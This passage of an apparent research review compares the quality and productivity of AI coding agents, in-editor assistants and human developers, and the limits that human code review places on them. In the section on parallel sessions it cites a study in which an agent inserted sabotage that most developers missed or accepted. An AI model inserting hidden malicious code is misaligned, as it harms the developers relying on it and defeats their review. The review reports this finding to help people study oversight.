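A line of code can survive because it works or because nobody has found the fault, so some studies look only at repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. The odds were 1.62 times those for people's pull requests, which implies a human rate of roughly 2.8%.

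*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) has the most recent data, covering commits to 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, lines written by agents were about as likely to change as lines written by people, but their rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher (95% interval 5% to 112%). The absolute difference was small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

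Xia and Miller also ran security scanners on the changed files before and after each commit. Agents introduced 14% more warnings per line of source code than people, and 51% more of the severe ones. For known vulnerabilities in the outside packages a project uses, the increases were 10% overall and 15% for severe ones. Kraishan found no such disadvantage, but he used a smaller set of patterns on earlier agents and counted pull requests with at least one match.

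The amount of later modification to agents' code, relative to people's, varied enormously between projects. It was about 6% higher for each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. Review may have caught faults before the merge, or well-run projects may review more of their pull requests. The share merged without review and five other project traits together explained only 6% of the variation.

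The evidence on bugs is mixed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from the same Python projects. They searched for later commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in the message, then traced the repaired lines back to the change that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than people's, though the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The tracing tool is also unreliable. In an earlier test, only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused a bug, and it missed a third of those that had.

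Commit messages don't reliably show why somebody changed a line. In one check for *Will It Survive?*, the security keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which raised the apparent share of preventive work, such as tests and security, among later changes to agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for bug fixes also depended on how they classified the commits. A modest increase in bug fixes is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

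The studies also disagree on who does the repairs. The same team found that people make most of the later changes to agents' code, while in Xia and Miller's data agents made nearly half of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also made about 70% of the fixes. That figure covers only verified fixes to pull requests, a narrower category than all edits to a line, and asking the agent to repair its own recent work may be the easiest way to get such a fix.

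### Why revert rates differ between studies

Xia and Miller estimate that agents' lines disappeared through reverts at 1.42 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54, which is compatible with a rate far below or far above the human one. Their method counts a line only if the reverting commit removed or changed it, so the unrelated logging change that would count against the date fix in Kraishan's study would not count here. Reverting a 1,000-line pull request affects 1,000 lines in their data but only one pull request in his. Neither method counts code that a developer rewrites by hand instead of reverting.

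Revert rates also depend on a repository's standards. A team with strict review and good tests rejects many bad changes before merging, while another team may merge within minutes and revert whatever breaks. A project can also have a low revert rate because it repairs faults in other ways. In dotnet/runtime, the incomplete Base64 fix led to a reopened issue, which a revert count would not include.

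Agents also receive different tasks from people. In *Will It Survive?*, 47% of Devin's pull requests added features, compared with 40% of people's. If new features are more likely to be reverted than small corrections, Devin's revert rate would be higher even if its code were equally good. Kraishan did not have the information to adjust for this.

Following merged code for longer reveals more reverts and can also change how agents compare with people. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found no difference between agents' and people's lines in the first two weeks, but after 90 days, agents' surviving lines were 35% less likely to change than people's. The later gap is uncertain because the pull requests from every agent except Devin were mostly merged later in the year than people's.

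### The missing record of in-editor work

Researchers have to know who or what wrote code before they can track it after a merge. A commit of in-editor work normally carries only the developer's name, and it may mix handwritten lines with the assistant's, so even a co-author mark would not show which lines the assistant wrote.

Much of the available evidence on in-editor tools covers either code that has not yet been merged or whole codebases. Kraishan cites a laboratory study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of early Copilot's completions were vulnerable in scenarios chosen to test security. The study did not measure how many of those completions a developer would have accepted. GitClear, a company that analyses code, studied about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023, before remote agents were common. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab report that GitClear found a rise in the share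 of lines developers rewrote or reverted within two weeks as AI assistants spread. But GitClear did not identify which lines came from an assistant, so something else may have caused the rise.

In the studies of merged code, "human" means code without an agent's mark, and Xia and Miller acknowledge that some of it may contain completions or pasted AI output. They expect this to make agents and people look more alike, but it could also exaggerate the difference if the unmarked AI code needs fixes less often than handwritten code. In an invented example, 4% of handwritten changes and 6% of remote agents' changes later need a fix, a true ratio of 1.5. If half of the "human" changes came from an in-editor assistant and also needed fixes 6% of the time, the baseline would rise to 5% and the ratio would fall to 1.2. If developers' supervision cut the assistant's rate to 3%, the baseline would instead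 fall to 3.5% and the ratio would rise to 1.7.

The agent group is mixed too. Xia and Miller identify agents by names and signatures in commits, which, like AIDev's marks, can also come from attended sessions. *Will It Survive?* includes an audit of 325 merged agent pull requests. The agent alone made the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person both contributed in 22%, and a person alone made them in 6%. The history of the remaining 5% was unclear.

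So none of these comparisons can separate unattended work from attended work. That would require a record made while the developer was working, like SWE-chat's session logs. Researchers could then track the committed lines after the merge, although developers who agree to record their sessions may not be typical.

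## What do direct comparisons of the two arrangements find?

In an experiment, researchers assign the tools and record the work as it happens, so they don't have to guess from a commit how it was made. Three small experiments have compared more and less autonomous tools, and two larger studies followed projects before and after they adopted one. None of the five isolated the effect of where the agent ran or how closely somebody watched it.

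### Copilot against OpenHands

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to solve programming tasks with both GitHub Copilot and OpenHands. All of the students used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent before. They spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. Copilot ran in their own editor, while OpenHands ran as a web application with a chat panel and a view of the agent's changes. OpenHands worked remotely but not unattended, because the participants stayed in conversation with it.

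Each participant did the same type of task with both tools. Some fixed a bug in an open-source Python project, some added a feature, such as a dark-mode switch for a chart, and some collected data from the web and analysed it. For the bug and data tasks, the researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

| Result | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
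| Participant's own time on a correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the halving of effort depends on how the researchers measured it. With Copilot, they counted all the time from start to finish. With OpenHands, they counted only the time between the agent stopping and starting again, when the participant was reading the result or writing the next message. A participant watching the agent work counted as making no effort. The total time was about the same, so a developer gains only by doing something else while the agent works. These participants had nothing else to do, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there". The times also exclude failed attempts, and a quarter of 20 participants is only five people, so the Copilot average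 comes from very few solutions.

Much of the saving came from handing routine work to the agent. With Copilot, participants had to install the right version of Python and the packages the project needed, which took one of them about eight minutes. OpenHands did this itself, and also ran and debugged the code. This advantage comes from the agent's autonomy rather than from where it runs, since an agent on the participant's own machine could have done the same.

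Participants reported that OpenHands let them do tasks they could not have done before and required less mental effort. They had no clear preference on speed, satisfaction or staying in the flow of work. Just over half (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One participant felt that the agent's work was "kind of hidden", and another had not expected it to create ten files with more than 1,000 lines each.

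Participants solved more tasks with OpenHands but tended to prefer Copilot for future work. Habit may partly explain this, since they already used Copilot every week.

The experiment changed several things at once. OpenHands always used Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose from several models that Chen and colleagues considered similarly capable. Copilot's chat panel also already had an agent mode, so the tools were less different than the labels "copilot" and "agent" suggest. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands. The experiment took place in April and May 2025, and both products have changed a lot since.

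### Two modes in the same editor

Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, kept the product the same by comparing two modes of Copilot. In Ask mode, the assistant answers questions and the developer edits the files, while in Agent mode the assistant edits them. They gave 24 developers tasks that a newcomer to an existing codebase might receive.

Agent mode cut the average completion time by 61.7% compared with Ask mode, and developers rated their workload 57.4% lower on a standard questionnaire. Their code was not significantly more correct, but with only 24 developers, a moderate improvement or decline could have gone undetected.

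In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the more autonomous tool more than doubled the share of correct solutions. The 40-minute limit may explain part of the difference, because participants struggled to finish the data tasks with Copilot in time, and those who ran out of time had no correct solution to count.

Appelt and Glauben compared two Copilot modes that both work in the editor while the developer is present. They therefore tested the effect of how much of the work the AI does, and their results can't show what happens when an agent runs on another machine or the developer leaves.

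They also found that developers using Agent mode moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, and worry that this could lead to over-reliance and a loss of skill. But how much a developer types is a poor measure of how carefully they check. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

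### The same model with different tools

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools that used the same editor and the same model, GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

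The students had 50 minutes to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from any snippets in the questions. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The researchers had not told them about the questions or the second task in advance.

Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions. They were not much better at adding features, even though they started from better code. After adjustment for the quality of the starting code, students who had used the chatbot were better at adding features. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent gave students better code to build on but left them less able to work with it.

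How students reviewed the agent's edits may have mattered too. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for the six who moved on to another prompt and let the edits be accepted automatically. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so reviewing style may not explain the whole gap. Even this group scored below the chatbot group's average.

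Someone who assigns a task to a remote agent may see even less of the code as it's written, so the same loss of understanding seems likely. But the experiment didn't test this, because all the participants were present while the AI worked. They were also students working for course credit, and the chatbot was far more restricted than the assistants developers normally use.

### Projects that adopted agents

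Small experiments can't show what happens to a project over several months. To study this, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, looked at whether agents have a different effect on projects that already used AI in the editor. They used AIDev data, extended to cover pull requests from January 2024 to November 2025.

#### Matching and grouping the projects

1. The researchers selected projects with at least 10 stars and at least 10 agent pull requests. A project's adoption date was the month of its first agent pull request, most often between April and July 2025.
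2. They searched each project for configuration files from Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf, another AI editor. Projects with such a file before their first agent pull request were "IDE first", or editor AI first. Those without any such file during the study were "agent first".
3. For each project, they looked for others that had not adopted an agent but had seemed about equally likely to. A statistical model estimated this likelihood, called a propensity score, from the project's age and its recent and past activity, such as pull requests, issues and stars.
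4. Each adopting project received up to three matches in the same main programming language. The researchers kept only matches with the same history of editor AI.

This left 401 agent-first projects with 606 matches, and 117 editor-AI-first projects with only 73 matches.

#### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a project makes 100 commits a month before it adopts an agent and 150 afterwards. Some of that growth might have happened without the agent. If similar projects without an agent grew from 100 to 120 over the same months, the adopting project would probably have reached about 120 too. The estimated effect is then 150 ÷ 120 = 1.25, or a 25% increase.

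This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Agarwal and colleagues work with logarithms, so the subtraction gives a percentage effect. Their projects adopted agents in different months, so they first used the months without an agent to predict what each project would have done:

predicted outcome = the project's usual level + the general level that month + adjustments for changes in size, age and activity

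The effect is the average gap between actual and predicted outcomes after adoption. For example, a gap of 0.309 on the logarithmic scale means 36% more commits than predicted (e^0.309 − 1 ≈ 0.36).

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted an agent. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups' trends already differed before adoption.

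#### Speed and code quality

The researchers measured speed by commits and lines added each month. They measured quality with a scanner that examines code without running it. The scanner counts warnings about possible bugs, security flaws and hard-to-maintain code, and scores complexity, meaning how difficult the code is to follow.

The table gives the effects from the first version of the paper and the published version. The results for agent-first projects are the same in both. The 95% intervals, in brackets, are calculated from the published standard errors.

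| Outcome | Agent first | Editor AI first, first version | Editor AI first, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +4% | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines added | +77% (+44% to +116%) | +1% | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +17% | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Complexity | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +35% | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

All four increases are statistically significant for agent-first projects, but only the rise in complexity is significant for projects that already used editor AI. The results for commits and lines added in projects that already used editor AI are compatible with either a moderate gain or a moderate loss, so they don't rule out an effect of agents on speed. Still, the difference between the two groups in commits and lines added is unlikely to be due to chance.

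Agent-first projects had the biggest gains in the month they adopted an agent, when commits roughly doubled and lines added roughly tripled. Lines added then stayed at least 49% above the predicted level for six months. Projects with earlier editor AI made 16% to 28% more commits in the first three months, but by the sixth month their commits were an estimated 35% or so below the predicted level.

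The results for projects that used editor AI first changed because that group shrank. Agarwal and colleagues had 167 such projects, with 92 matches, in the first version. The published paper also defines agent-first projects more strictly, although both versions include 401 of them. The first version required only that a project had no sign of editor AI before it adopted an agent. The overall complexity figure in the abstract rose from about 35% to about 39%.

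#### Differences before adoption

In the projects that had used editor AI earlier, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused it. Editor AI might have, or these projects might have been growing in a way that the projects they were matched with were not.

Agarwal and colleagues found isolated differences of this kind in both complexity and warnings. They don't think the differences are widespread enough to show a clear violation of parallel trends, but in the published version they add that the differences are "concerning". The complexity result for this group is therefore weaker than its statistical significance suggests.

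#### What the two groups can show

Both groups adopted agents, so the comparison shows how much an agent adds to a project with no visible editor AI and to one that already has some. It doesn't show whether remote agents work better than editor assistants.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with editor AI had already made the easier gains. Those projects were also more popular and much busier, with a median of 740 pull requests compared with 122 for agent-first projects. A large project may take longer to review and merge an agent's work. Some agent-first projects probably used editor AI too, which would go undetected because completions leave no trace in a repository. AIDev identifies agents by marks that attended sessions can also leave, so some of the "agent" work may have come from a developer's own terminal.

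### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same method to study Cursor. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu worked on this study too. The team matched 806 projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that had not.

| Outcome | Cursor | Agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, not significant | +36% |
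| Lines added | +29% | +77% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months. Warnings and code complexity also rose, and those increases lasted. The Cursor results passed the researchers' checks for differences before adoption, but some of the agent results did not.

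A faster-growing project gathers more code that needs attention. He and colleagues used a separate model to track size, speed and quality from month to month, and found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings beyond what this growth explained. Complexity was still about 9% higher after accounting for growth, so much of the 42% increase in complexity may reflect larger codebases rather than worse code. Agarwal and colleagues report no equivalent model for agents, and their complexity figures could also shrink if growth were taken into account.

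The month-to-month model also suggested that complexity slows later work, but complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. He et al. therefore think that many developers were excited at first, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, projects did speed up.

#### How far the two studies can be compared

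The outcomes and the statistical method are nearly identical, so it is reasonable to compare the general pattern. In both studies, speed rose most at the start, while warnings and complexity stayed higher. It is much harder to conclude that agents working through pull requests speed up a project more than Cursor does, for several reasons:

- **Use after adoption:** Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least 10 agent pull requests. A project that tried an agent twice and gave up was left out, whereas the Cursor study kept projects that stopped using the editor. This alone could make agents look more productive.
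- **Dates:** most of the Cursor projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, and most of the agent projects adopted one between April and July 2025, when models had improved.
- **Projects:** half of the Cursor projects had 18 pull requests or fewer, compared with a median of 122 for the agent-first group.
- **Other AI tools:** nearly half of the Cursor projects had files suggesting that somebody might also have used another AI tool, most often Copilot.

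Cursor also changed during the study, adding an agent in November 2024 and making it the default in February 2025. Some early adopters therefore used Cursor for edits across several files but not as an agent. Analysing the earlier and later adopters separately did not change the main results.

### What a clean comparison would need

The table shows what each study changed and whether it can separate location from supervision.

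| Study | What differed | Location | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Product, autonomy and sometimes the model | Own editor or hosted web application | Developer present in both |
| Appelt and Glauben | Autonomy | Editor in both | Developer present in both |
| Balepur and colleagues | Who wrote the code | Editor in both | Student present in both |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agent adoption, with or without earlier editor AI | Mixed | Mixed |
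| He and colleagues | Cursor adoption | Mainly the editor | Not recorded |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang distinguish agents that work alongside a developer from those that work alone, but they do so by the tools people use and don't assign the same task to both arrangements. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have changed only location or supervision while keeping the model, task and developer the same, though one may exist.

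Such an experiment could use four conditions. The agent would run on either the developer's machine or a remote one, and the developer would either follow the run and be free to interrupt it, or see only the finished pull request. The model, harness, instructions, permissions and time limit would stay the same. Chou and colleagues used this approach on a smaller scale to test their map of a project's code, which was the only difference between the two groups.

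If the software environment were also identical, running it in a data centre should hardly affect the code, so any large difference in errors would come from supervision. To see why location matters in practice, researchers could then restore the usual differences one at a time, for example by cutting off the internet or removing access to a Windows machine, the lack of which hindered Copilot's agent in dotnet/runtime.

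Each developer would need to work in all four conditions, because developers differ in how closely they supervise agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 12% of respondents closely supervised an agent even when it was writing or running tests, while 13% let it plan independently. If cautious developers chose to watch and relaxed ones chose to leave, researchers could mistake a difference between people for an effect of supervision. But a developer who has fixed the date bug once will remember the American customers the second time. The researchers would have to give each developer a different task in each condition, and rotate the tasks so that every task appears in all four.

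Researchers could plant defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their experiment, to measure how many errors people miss. This is harder in a live run, because the agent may write different code each time. Researchers could replay one recorded run to every developer, but once a developer interrupts it, the agent would have to continue from that developer's correction, and the runs would no longer be identical.

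Measured time savings also depend on whether waiting is counted. In Chen and colleagues' results, the same agent can halve the time or save none, depending on that choice. For unattended work, researchers would also need to include the reviewer's time. Otherwise, a remote agent could look efficient because it had moved the work to a colleague.

The study would also have to be larger than the experiments so far. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix about 60% of the silent defects. If live supervision reduced that to 40%, researchers would need about 95 tasks with supervision and 95 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming that the results of different tasks are independent. Detecting an improvement of ten percentage points would require roughly four times as many tasks.

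## How far does human review limit what remote agents add?

If a remote agent opens ten pull requests and the only reviewer has time for four, the other six add nothing until someone reviews them. Faster agents would mostly lengthen the queue. In the largest test of this idea, Demirer and colleagues find that AI tools increase the amount of code developers produce far more than the number of releases they publish. They attribute the gap to the human work between producing code and releasing it.

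### Large gains in code, small gains in releases

The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and combines their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never adopted it but had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because a developer who appears not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. They then compared how far each person's activity 21 to 30 weeks after the adoption date had moved from its earlier average.

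People who start using a remote agent also tend to use attended agents more. To separate the two agents' contributions, the researchers credited the remote agent with the work in its own pull requests and attended agents with the rest of the growth.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Attended agents | Remote agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
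| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The commit figures add up to the study's headline results: a gain of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with attended agents as well, and 180% with all three. The total for releases is only 30%. (A release is a packaged version of the software, with a version number and a list of changes.)

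The 180% and 30% figures are not fully comparable. The total for releases excludes remote agents, because these agents do not publish releases themselves and the researchers could not isolate what they contributed. The release figures also cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool. The commit analysis included 57,377 adopters of Copilot's cloud agent, while the release analysis included 7,335. Both totals combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025.

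The averages give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Remote agents added 105% to the commits of the least active quarter of developers but only 7% to those of the most active quarter. A team of busy professionals might therefore gain much less than the average.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. The researchers checked for this with two products that don't involve AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, was associated with a 23% rise in commits. Subtracting the entire Docker rise would still leave most of the gain from attended agents.

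### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain that runs from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. When AI does the work at one stage, the useful output of that stage is

min(a, φh)

where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ (phi) is how much output a unit of review time can cover. The smaller quantity sets the limit. Suppose agents open 20 pull requests, and a reviewer has two hours and can check three an hour. Useful output is min(20, 3 × 2) = 6. Doubling the number of agents changes nothing, but a third hour of review raises it to nine.

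Each stage then combines what it receives from the previous stage with further effort, such as integrating the changes and making design decisions. If the supply from the previous stage grows by a factor of A and this effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its supply rises by 1%, for small changes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra supply can replace effort. If σ is close to zero, a stage needs supply and effort in nearly fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs cars and drivers. If σ is above one, plentiful supply can largely make up for scarce effort.

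The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ = −0.75 ÷ 0.25 = −3. Taking θ = 0.5 as an illustration, suppose the supply of code triples:

[0.5 × 3⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5185^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

When the supply of code triples, the next stage grows by about 24%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the result is 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, a gain of 26%, so increasing the supply beyond triple adds at most about two percentage points.

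The researchers' own estimate of θ is higher, at about 0.75. At that value, tripling the supply would raise the next stage's output by 53%, and unlimited supply would raise it by 59%. The gain also shrinks at each later stage, so the table applies the formula five times, starting from the 228% increase in lines with autocomplete.

| Stage | Increase from the formula | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
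| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The fit is close partly because the researchers chose θ and σ to match these five measurements. They assumed that both values are the same at every stage and that people's effort at later stages does not change. They used only autocomplete for the estimate, because agents also help with later stages. The release figures support that reasoning, because with these values even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. If the model is right, the 20% gain from attended agents must come partly from help with later stages.

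The estimate is also weak evidence about review in particular. With autocomplete, the gain in files is much smaller than the gain in lines, and that drop comes before a colleague has reviewed anything. Wordy code may also have inflated the number of lines. The researchers counted a developer's pull requests when they were opened and did not measure review time. The limit could just as well lie in testing, design or deciding what to build.

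The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026. Each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet. Counting releases has a similar weakness, because one release can contain more or better work than the last.

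### A company that reviewed less

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the review stage directly, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Several of its researchers also worked on the Cursor study. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

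| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of that. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attributed growth of about 1.46 times to AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. However, these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

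Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

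Careful review did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest 10% of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up because fewer changes went through careful review.

The model assigns no value to AI output that nobody reviews. But the company merged a lot of unreviewed output, and its measures of quality barely changed. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Pull request authors opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change more often than after other changes, but they also opened new features more often, so they may have been busier.

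These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but a stable revert rate can mean more reverts as the number of pull requests grows. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimates imply 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or faults in new AI-written code. They also had no data on outages or on how easy the code is to maintain.

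Most of the work came from Cursor and Claude Code, and the company's own agents arrived only near the end of the study. The study therefore shows what happens when AI of any kind produces more than people can review, but doesn't isolate the effect of remote agents. The company was also a favourable case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

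Review is under similar pressure at other organisations. At Cloudflare, the four-week average of merge requests rose from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700 as AI use spread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, including those with no sign of AI. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

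### Maintainers who set the pace

At the other extreme, some projects had hardly anyone working on them. *Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes an agent from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, that labels issues, answers questions and proposes fixes in neglected repositories. Maintainers stay in control by reviewing its pull requests.

*The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* (Syme) reports on 13 open-source repositories that used such assistance and together closed 578 issues. The median repository closed issues eight times as fast as before and merged pull requests ten times as fast. These multiples are large partly because many of the projects had been dormant. A project that used to close one issue every two months would reach eight times its old rate by closing four a month.

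Syme identifies the rate at which maintainers decide to act as the most important factor. This finding supports the view that human decisions limit what an agent can add, though it comes from the company that makes the agent. It also shows that an agent can add a lot when what a project lacked was someone to write the fixes. A maintainer with an hour a week might not be able to fix ten old bugs but might be able to review ten small pull requests.

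### Attention across parallel sessions

Someone who runs several agents at once has more to do than review finished work. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced users at Microsoft's research organisation. They typically ran three sessions at once, and the most anyone ran in their usual setup was eight. One person described handing small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions.

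The interviewees mostly started extra sessions to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first. They then had to decide which tasks could run side by side, keep agents from editing the same files and remember which window held which task. Some didn't notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. One said that with five or six sessions he was nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent, so it felt like full-time coding again.

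Nobody can read everything several agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second from a coding agent, compared with about 5 for an adult reading ordinary prose. Three agents working continuously would therefore produce text roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as a person can read it, and code usually takes longer to read than prose. They also cite a study in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

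Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help developers supervise several coding agents at once. It has a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on others, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that highlights agents waiting for input. Sixteen developers completed short coding tasks with and without the tool. When using it, they finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, on average. They also said keeping track of the agents took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup.

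Participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The dashboard helped them decide where to look, but they still had to judge the code. If developers use such a tool to start more sessions, their colleagues may have more pull requests to review.

### Ways to manage the review queue

In the model, a team can add review time, cover more in each hour of review, or produce less. It can add review time by using more reviewers or working longer days. Scientific American cites an analysis of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, but their commits outside normal hours also rose by 19.6%. At the company He and colleagues studied, extra working days explained at most a fifth of the added output.

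#### Limits on open pull requests

GitHub promotes pull request limits as a way to manage the volume of contributions. Published evidence on their effect is lacking, but the effect on waiting time can be estimated. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number of open pull requests divided by the number finished each day. For a team that finishes ten a day, a limit that cut open pull requests from 30 to ten would reduce the average wait from three days to one.

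The team still finishes ten a day, so the limit doesn't add capacity. Tasks now wait before the agent starts, while the team can still change or drop them. The limit also reduces the risk that a finished branch goes out of date while it waits for review. In dotnet/runtime, one engineer assigned tasks during a flight that took his colleagues hours to review. With a limit, he would have had to choose which tasks to assign first.

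#### Smaller changes

Some evidence suggests that smaller changes get through review more easily. In dotnet/runtime, the team merged the agent's smallest changes most often. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, and suggest that a narrower scope may be the reason. Easier tasks could also explain both results.

In He and colleagues' data, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, even after adjusting for the size of the change.

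Splitting a change can also increase review time. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to understand the purpose of any pull request and one minute to read every ten lines. A 300-line pull request takes 35 minutes. Five 60-line pull requests take 55 minutes, because the reviewer has to understand the purpose of each one. The extra 20 minutes may be worthwhile if the reviewer would otherwise skim the large pull request, or if the team can reject one part and keep the rest.

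#### Review by risk

He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, setting targets for how many people review and how thoroughly, and tracking which code people no longer read. They did not test these measures.

A team with 100 pull requests and 20 hours for review each week can spend 12 minutes on each. If 60 are harmless enough to skip, the other 40 can get 30 minutes each. But somebody has to identify the harmless ones correctly. The mistaken date fix changes a single line, so a rule based on size would let it through. A rule requiring human review of any change to invoices or payments would send it to a reviewer, who would still have to think of the American customers to notice the mistake.

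#### Automatic merging of low-risk work

Automatic merging goes further by removing people from the decision, which makes φ infinite in the model. The best evidence on automatic approval comes from the company in He and colleagues' study. As more changes bypassed human review, the time taken by the slowest tenth of all pull requests fell from its peak of about 66 hours, and the share of reverts did not rise. But the company did not choose at random which changes to approve automatically, so the result doesn't show that the same rule would be safe for riskier work.

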